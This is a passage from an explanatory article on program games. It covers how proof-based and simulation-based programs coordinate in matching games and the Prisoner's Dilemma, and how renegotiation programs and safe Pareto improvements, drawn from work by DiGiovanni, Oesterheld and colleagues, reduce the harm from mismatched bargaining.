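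In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in this kind of proof search, so the programmer has to make the program look for the good outcome first. That outcome is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in pure coordination both ways of matching are equally good, so a programmer can't use the payoffs to decide which proof the program should look for first.

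Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems. They write that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn any finite game between themselves into "a coordination or bargaining game", but they don't show how to resolve it.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is easier

Programs that use quite different methods can work well together in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* compares four of them. One is the grounded program, and another is DUPOC, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent does. The other two are variants of DUPOC:

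- CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.
- PrudentBot looks for the same proof as DUPOC, but also requires a proof that the opponent would probably defect against a program that always defects. This lets it take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone.

Any two of the four programs cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium, if e is small enough and PrudentBot isn't too strict. A program that cooperates only with exact copies is incompatible with all four.

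DUPOC and the grounded program cooperate with each other even though they use different methods. If DUPOC cooperates, the grounded program does too, either by default or by copying. So if there were a proof that the grounded program cooperates, DUPOC would find it and cooperate, and the grounded program would then cooperate as well. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

All four programs are designed to reach mutual cooperation. Each cooperates if its proof or simulation succeeds and defects otherwise. Their authors didn't need to agree on this target beforehand, because mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. Different authors have even defined the same program in different ways. *Is there only one FairBot?* shows that three different-looking definitions of FairBot are logically equivalent.

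The programs are no longer compatible if one programmer changes what their program tries to prove. The mirror image of DUPOC cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. At level 0, DUPOC cooperates and the mirror image defects. From level 1 on, DUPOC defects and the mirror image cooperates, so the mirror image's programmer gets a payoff of 0. This can happen even if both programmers wanted mutual cooperation, because one made cooperation the default while the other required a proof of it.

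Numerical settings can also be incompatible. If e = 0.05, the grounded program defects against an unconditional defector with probability 0.95. A PrudentBot that requires this probability to be at least 0.9 cooperates. One that requires 0.99 defects, and the grounded program then defects too, except in the 5% of cases where it cooperates by default.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a similar problem with time limits. A program called BudgetBot simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the result, but defects if it runs out of time. It therefore defects against a slow opponent that would have cooperated. The post also describes a program meant to avoid long simulations by editing its opponent's code. This program replaces every simulation of itself with "cooperate" and checks whether the edited opponent could still defect. This works against a grounded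 program. But two copies of the editing program defect against each other, because neither contains a simulation to replace, so neither can confirm that the other is harmless.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that can't reach a conclusion has a reason to defect, because cooperating could leave it with a payoff of 0. A pure coordination game has no such safe move. A program that runs out of time can play its default, and if both programs have the same default, they still match.

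The argument about DUPOC and the grounded program also applies to matching games. A grounded program with default A always matches ProofA, by the same use of Löb's theorem. It still does well against ProofB, matching it with probability 1 − e. The grounded program plays A with probability e whatever ProofB does, so ProofB can't prove that its opponent always plays B. It can't prove that its opponent always plays A either, so it falls back on B. The grounded program copies this B unless it stops first.

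The table gives the probability of a match in pure coordination for programs with the same or different conventions. For CliqueBots, the convention is the agreed slot. For grounded programs it is the default, and for proof-based programs it is both the search order and the default. Any two grounded programs have the same e.

| Programs | Same convention | Different conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Two CliqueBots | 1 if the texts are identical, otherwise 1/2 | 1/2 |
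| Two grounded programs with private randomness | 1 | Just under 1/2 |
| Two grounded programs with a shared sequence | 1 | 0 |
| Two proof-based programs | 1 | 0 |
| One grounded and one proof-based program | 1 | 1 − e |

Two programs that follow different conventions do best when they also use different methods. A match requires one program to give way and the other not to, and the grounded program gives way while ProofB doesn't. Two copies of either method lack this difference, because they are identical apart from their slots and treat each other in exactly the same way.

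### Adopting the other program's convention

When a program sees that the other follows a different convention, it can adopt that convention, but this works only if the other program doesn't also switch. If both switch, each plays the slot the other would have chosen, and they miss again. Two lottery programs that adopt each other's odds have the same problem.

A more sophisticated program for player 1 might predict that player 2's program is about to switch to A, and therefore stay at A. But if player 2's program reasons the same way, it stays at B.

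More foresight doesn't help two programs coordinate if both have the same amount. Suppose a program of depth 0 plays its own slot (A for player 1, B for player 2), and a program of any greater depth plays what the other program would play at one depth lower. Player 1's program plays A if its depth is even and B if it is odd, while player 2's does the opposite. They match only if one depth is even and the other is odd, so programs of equal depth never match.

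Grounded programs follow the same pattern, and their depth is the length of the chain. Programs that use a shared sequence have the same depth, so they never match. With private randomness, each program has its own random depth, so one depth is even and the other odd almost half the time. Levels 0 and 1 of the calculation for ProofA and ProofB correspond to depths 0 and 1.

If the programs randomise independently over whether to switch, exactly one of them switches at most half the time, as in the anti-coordination game.

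Random identifiers in the code, like those that assign roles in the anti-coordination game, work much better. If the program with the higher number switches to the other's slot, the two almost always match, whichever slots they started with.

But the rule that the higher number gives way is itself a convention. If player 2's programmer has the lower number give way instead, two programs with different slots either both switch or both stay, so they miss each other. A program could include another rule for settling disagreements about this one, but the programmers might disagree about that rule too.

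Adding such a rule can still improve the odds. Suppose the programs have different slots, and the programmers choose the same rule for deciding between them with probability m. If they choose different rules, suppose that the rules are unrelated and pick the same slot half the time. The overall probability of a match is then

m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2.

If "use the slot that comes first in the alphabet" is as obvious as heads in Schelling's experiment, then m = 0.75 and the programs match 87.5% of the time. This estimate assumes that the players don't care which slot they match on. In the battle of the sexes they do care, so player 2's programmer has a reason to write a rule that favours B.

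## The case for programs that renegotiate after a mismatch

Even careful programmers may write programs whose choices don't match. A more modest aim is to reduce the harm from mismatches. On this view, programmers should expect mismatches and write programs that detect a coming one and switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

### Stubborn programs

Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé illustrate the problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* with the Scheduling Game, which adds a third slot to the running battle-of-the-sexes example. The players get (3, 1) if they meet at Slot 1, (1, 3) at Slot 2, and (1, 1) at Slot 3. If their programs name different slots, both get 0.

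Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to submit this program:

```
def Yielder(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == "always Slot 1":
        return Slot 1
    else:
        return Slot 2
```

Player 2 could have good reasons to write this program, since it gets a payoff of 3 against any program that gives way and avoids a mismatch with any program that never does. But player 1 can exploit it by submitting exactly "always Slot 1", which gets player 1 a payoff of 3.

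Let c be the probability that player 1 assigns to player 2 submitting Yielder, and suppose the only alternative is "always Slot 2". The stubborn program "always Slot 1" then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3c. Every other program gets at most 1, because both of player 2's possible programs play Slot 2 against it. This includes programs that read player 2's code and adapt, since their text differs from the stubborn program's and Yielder therefore doesn't yield to them. Player 1 therefore submits the stubborn program if c is above 1/3. If player 2 has the mirror-image belief, they submit "always Slot 2", and both players get 0.

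This pair of programs is a subjective equilibrium, a concept that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in the 1990s. In such an equilibrium, each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs about the other's program, but the beliefs can be wrong. The pair isn't a Nash equilibrium, since either player would gain by switching to the other's slot.

Many pairs of programs pass this test, so showing that a good program appears in some subjective equilibrium would mean little. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead try to show that players would choose to renegotiate under any beliefs that meet certain conditions. A 2026 post summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page goes further and argues that the habit of assuming equilibrium play hinders work on bargaining, and that researchers should state constraints on beliefs instead.

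### Improvements that hold whatever the default

Two stubborn programmers might reject a fair lottery even if someone offered it beforehand, because each expects to get 3 and the lottery gives 2 on average. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) raises the same difficulty with a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each. The better option depends on how they would play Chicken, which may be unclear.

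In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that avoid this question. In their model, players send representatives to play a game for them and don't know how the representatives will play it. The players can tell their representatives to use only some of the available moves and to value the outcomes differently. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if no player can end up worse off than under the original instructions, however the representatives play, and at least one player may end up better off.

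For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could agree to a lottery in which each wins with the same probability as it would in a war. They don't have to agree on who deserves the territory. Both keep their chances of winning it and avoid the damage from fighting.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) build such improvements from token games. The players commit to a rule, and then each writes down a move. The rule turns the two written moves into real moves and payments. In a version of Chicken, both players get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, but player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding.

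If player 1's paper is marked "dare" and player 2's is marked "swerve", then under the rule player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays 3 to player 2. The payoffs are (5, 3) instead of (5, 1). The rule treats the other pairs of papers similarly, so every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Each player gets −2 instead of −9 from a crash, and nobody gets less than before.

The rule changes only the zero point and unit of each player's payoffs. This doesn't affect the players' preferences, so they should write on paper what they would have played without the rule. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as an assumption: two games with the same structure and no strictly dominated moves have corresponding outcomes.

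A token game of this kind can't help in our running example, the battle of the sexes. Both matching outcomes already give the highest possible total payoff, so the rule has to leave player 1's payoffs of 3 and 1 unchanged. The only formula mv + b that does this is v itself, which leaves the payoff from a mismatch at 0.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this limit by having the players sell a contract to an outsider. Suppose the payoffs are in money and the contract pays 4 if the players' papers don't match. If the papers match, the players meet at the matching slot. Otherwise they still meet at A and hand over the 4 they receive. An outsider who expects mixed-equilibrium play, with mismatches 5/8 of the time, would pay up to 2.5 for the contract, or 1.25 to each player.

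The players keep this money whatever they write, so it doesn't affect their choices. Each expects 0.75 from the game as before, plus 1.25 from the sale. The total is 2, the same as from a fair lottery. Even a player certain of getting 3 would accept this arrangement, because they would then get 4.25. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that outside contracts can improve essentially any game whose total payoff varies between outcomes. In their experiments on randomly generated games, payments between the players produced larger and more frequent improvements than earlier methods did.

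But the players have to commit to a token game together before they play. The two programmers can't do that, so each would have to write a program that offers an improvement by itself.

### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such a program around an ordinary one, which they call its default. With two players, it works like this:

```
def Renegotiate(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source is not a renegotiation program:
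        return run(my_default, opponent_source)
    outcome = the moves the two defaults make against each other
    if my_proposal(outcome) == their_proposal(outcome):
        return my move in that proposal
    else:
        return my move in outcome
```

The program first checks whether its opponent has the same structure. If not, it plays as its default would. If so, it extracts both defaults from the source code and runs them against each other. This doesn't start an endless chain of simulations, because the defaults don't renegotiate.

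Each program also contains a rule that proposes a replacement for any wasteful outcome. The proposal must be at least as good for both players as the outcome it replaces. If both programs propose the same replacement, they play it. Otherwise, they play their default moves.

Suppose the defaults are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", and both programs propose Slot 3 after any mismatch. Because the defaults differ and the proposals agree, both programs play Slot 3. Each player gets 1 instead of 0, and neither programmer has to give up their original demand.

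A programmer also needs a reason to add renegotiation without knowing whether the other will. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something else, the players get what the defaults would have given them. If the proposals agree, neither player does worse. Adding renegotiation therefore never hurts, provided the other program doesn't respond to it by playing less favourably. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain it won't. They consider it implausible that anyone would punish a program for a feature that makes no difference to how it treats them.

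Yielder, however, breaks this assumption if it works exactly as written, because it plays Slot 1 only against the text "always Slot 1". A renegotiation program with that default has a different text, so Yielder plays Slot 2 against it and player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. The belief that made stubbornness attractive would then also discourage player 1 from renegotiating.

The problem disappears if player 2 also puts Yielder inside a renegotiation program, because the two defaults then play each other directly. It also disappears if Yielder checks for the opponent's default instead of comparing whole texts. The assumption rules out LoClique too, which kept a population at Lo by punishing every unfamiliar program. The assumption is reasonable for programmers who think about what code does, but not for programs that compare texts.

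### Accepting several outcomes

The programmers still have to make the same proposal. After a mismatch in the Scheduling Game, player 1 could propose Slot 1, Slot 3, or a coin flip between Slots 1 and 2, all of which are better for both players than 0. If player 1's program proposes Slot 1 and player 2's proposes Slot 2, the programs have mismatched again. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised that choosing among safe improvements can repeat the original bargaining problem.

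DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this difficulty by letting each program list a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule called a selection function chooses an outcome from the overlap. It must choose an efficient one, meaning no other outcome in the overlap is better for one player without being worse for the other.

Suppose player 1 accepts Slots 1 and 3, and player 2 accepts Slots 2 and 3. They meet at Slot 3, the only slot both accept. If player 2 had also accepted Slot 1, the selection function would have chosen Slot 1 over Slot 3, which gives player 2 the same payoff and player 1 a higher one. Player 1 can therefore accept Slot 3 as a fallback and still get a payoff of 3 if player 2 accepts Slot 1.

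With lotteries, adding a fallback can lower a player's payoff. Suppose the programs would otherwise agree on a lottery with expected payoffs of (2, 0.8), and player 1 adds (1, 1) to the acceptable set. If player 2 accepts (1, 1) too, the overlap contains both outcomes. Both are efficient within the overlap because each player prefers a different one. The selection function might therefore choose (1, 1), which would reduce player 1's expected payoff from 2 to 1.

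To avoid this, each program can choose its set after reading how the other program chooses. Player 1's program can then include (1, 1) when it would otherwise get 0 and leave it out when it would otherwise get 2.

### The Pareto meet minimum

These conditional sets lead to a guarantee that each player gets at least their worst payoff among the game's efficient outcomes. This pair of worst payoffs is the Pareto meet minimum, a concept from Matthew Rabin's work on communication before games. In the battle of the sexes, the efficient outcomes are the two matches and the lotteries between them. Player 1's worst payoff among these is 1, from meeting at B, and player 2's is also 1, from meeting at A. The guarantee is therefore (1, 1), while a fair lottery gives 2 each.

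The table compares this guarantee with the minimax values and with the highest payoff that both players can get equally.

| Game | Minimax values | Pareto meet minimum | Highest equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Hi-Lo | 2/3, 2/3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Battle of the sexes | 3/4, 3/4 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Lopsided battle of the sexes, with matches worth (4, 1) and (1, 2) | 4/5, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1.75, 1.75 |
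| Anti-coordination | 3/4, 3/4 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the matching games, renegotiation guarantees each player at least what they would get by giving in completely, even if both players hold out. The guarantee is worthless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because one player cooperating while the other defects is already an efficient outcome. Any change would hurt the defector, so the cooperator can be left with 0. Renegotiation is therefore useful mainly in matching games, where CliqueBot and FairBot are weak.

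The proof of the guarantee, Theorem 3 in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper, shows that players can safely add certain outcomes to their sets. Suppose the programs would otherwise end at (0, 0) in the Scheduling Game. Player 1 adds Slot 3, Slot 1 and the lotteries between them, which are the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. Player 2 likewise adds Slot 3, Slot 2 and the lotteries between them. If a player would already get more than the minimum, the added outcomes preserve that higher payoff.

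With player 2's program held fixed, the overlap and the payoffs stay the same if it accepts none of player 1's additions. Any additions it does accept are at least as good for both players as the outcome they would replace.

The theorem requires that when every new outcome is at least as good for both players as the selection function's old choice, its new choice is too. So neither player ever loses by adding these outcomes. If both add them, both sets contain Slot 3, and each player gets at least 1.

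The theorem assumes that players are certain that other programs won't punish the use of conditional sets or become less accommodating in response to the added outcomes. It also assumes that the game has enough intermediate outcomes, such as lotteries, for each player to have something to add.

Under these assumptions, adding the outcomes never makes a player worse off, but it may not make the player better off. Two programmers who are each certain that the other will yield expect no benefit from a fallback, so leaving it out remains a subjective equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose the larger set.

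### Why the guarantee stops there

Player 1 could offer a better fallback, such as a coin flip between Slots 1 and 2, which gives each player 2. But then a player 2 who would have accepted Slot 1 for a payoff of 1 could refuse it and get 2 from the fallback. If the fallback is Slot 3, refusing Slot 1 gives player 2 no more than accepting it. The Pareto meet minimum is the most that each player can offer without rewarding the other for refusing.

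Negotiating for more rounds might help the programs, but it needn't help much. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this in Proposition 5, in their paper's appendix, for programs that renegotiate for several rounds, each starting from the outcome of the last. The result holds even if every round must make both players strictly better off.

For example, suppose the programs have ten rounds and start at (1, 1). Player 1 expects player 2 to give way almost completely by the last round, so that player 1 can get 2.9 by letting player 2's payoff rise to 1.1. Player 1's best plan is then to raise the limit on player 2's payoff by 0.01 in each round. Player 2 expects the same of player 1 and follows the same plan. Both payoffs improve in every round but reach only 1.1, whereas a fair lottery would have given each player 2.

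The final payoffs can be arbitrarily close to (1, 1) in any game that has a suitable range of outcomes and in which no two players can both get their best payoff. Renegotiation need not end near (1, 1), since players with more accurate beliefs could do much better. But the assumptions that protect players from a complete mismatch still allow them to be stubborn about everything above the minimum.

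### Whether a fallback encourages stubbornness

Insurance can make people take more risks, and a fallback can have the same effect. Suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 will accept Slot 2 with probability r. Without a fallback, insisting on Slot 2 gives player 2 an expected payoff of 3r, and giving in to Slot 1 gives 1, so player 2 insists only if r is above 1/3. If player 1's program always offers Slot 3 after a disagreement, insisting gives

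3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r,

which is more than 1 whenever r is above zero. Player 2 now has no reason to give in.

This is a reason to doubt the assumption that the other program won't become less accommodating. Player 2 neither gains nor loses by being stubborn towards a player 1 who never accepts Slot 2, and may gain 2 if player 1 turns out to be flexible. If player 2 would have accepted Slot 1 without the fallback, offering it could reduce player 1's payoff from 3 to 1.

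The Center on Long-Term Risk, which employed all three of the paper's authors, published an agenda for further work in April 2026. In it, DiGiovanni accepts a version of this objection, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. He writes that the algorithm for conditional sets "should be reworked" because it offers the fallback unconditionally and "invites exploitation". He proposes offering the fallback only to a program that doesn't bargain harder as a result. This repair looks straightforward, but the agenda leaves the formal check for later.

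Readable code makes the repair possible in principle. Player 1's program can work out which outcomes player 2's program would accept with and without the fallback offer, and withdraw the offer if it would lead player 2's program to accept fewer of them. Player 2's program then gains nothing by getting tougher in response to the offer, because player 1's program would withdraw it.

But the code doesn't show what player 2's programmer would have written if renegotiation had been impossible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda distinguishes two conditions that a program might have to meet. Participation independence requires a player to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the renegotiation. Foreknowledge independence requires a player to make the same demand they would have made if they had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. A negotiator who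 always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% if they hadn't expected a fallback, meets the first condition but fails the second.

A program can check the first condition by reading code, but the second depends on the programmer's reasoning. The improvement is therefore safe only relative to the default programs the players actually wrote. If the prospect of renegotiation led players to write more aggressive defaults, they could do worse than if nobody had thought of renegotiating. The agenda leaves open whether programs need to meet the second condition.

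DiGiovanni gives another reason to question the assumption about punishment. Programs might base their demands on crude facts about an opponent, such as whether it renegotiates at all, because a more detailed response could let the opponent manipulate them. A program that refuses to renegotiate could then demand more from every program that does. The results also assume that both players commit at the same time. According to the agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the researchers still have to check it.

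### The shared selection function

Both programs also need to recognise each other and use the same selection function. This requirement is weaker than CliqueBot's because the programs' defaults and acceptable sets can differ, but each program must be able to find these parts in the other's code. Two programmers who invented renegotiation independently would probably mark these parts differently, so their programs would fall back on their defaults.

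DiGiovanni and colleagues take the selection function as given. They accept that players must agree on one, just as they must agree on a programming language for programs that compare texts, but argue that this is a pure coordination problem with no conflict of interest. Suppose both players accept Slots 1 and 2, and one selection function chooses Slot 1 while another chooses Slot 2. The players can reach Slot 2 under either function if their programs accept only Slot 2. More generally, players can reach any result under one function that they could reach under the other by changing the sets of outcomes their programs accept.

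If the programmers expect each other to adjust in this way, they should expect the same results from either function and have no reason to prefer one. But this expectation is an extra assumption. A programmer who thinks the other will accept both slots regardless would prefer the function that chooses their own favourite, and the conflict would return.

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a variant of the program game to show how the players could settle on a selection function. One player names a function, and the others reply in turn. A player with no preference between functions has no reason to reject the one already named. But this variant adds communication that the original game doesn't have, and in pure coordination a single message would already be enough for the players to agree on a slot.

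How much the theorem assumes therefore depends on the game. In the Scheduling Game, if two stubborn programs add only the outcomes in the proof, Slot 3 is the only outcome they both accept. Every selection function chooses it, so the programs could use different selection functions without harm as long as they still recognised each other. In this game, renegotiation turns a mismatch into a payoff of 1 each, even if the players haven't agreed on a slot beforehand.

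In pure coordination, the programmers still have to coordinate on a selection function, even though the theorem appears to guarantee more there because the Pareto meet minimum is the full payoff of (1, 1). Suppose the defaults are "always A" and "always B". Each program adds both ways of matching to its set, since both give (1, 1), so the overlap contains both and the selection function has to choose between them. If one programmer's function takes the alphabetically first option and the other's takes the last, one program plays A and the other plays B. If the programs instead reject each other for having different functions, they play their defaults, which also don't match.
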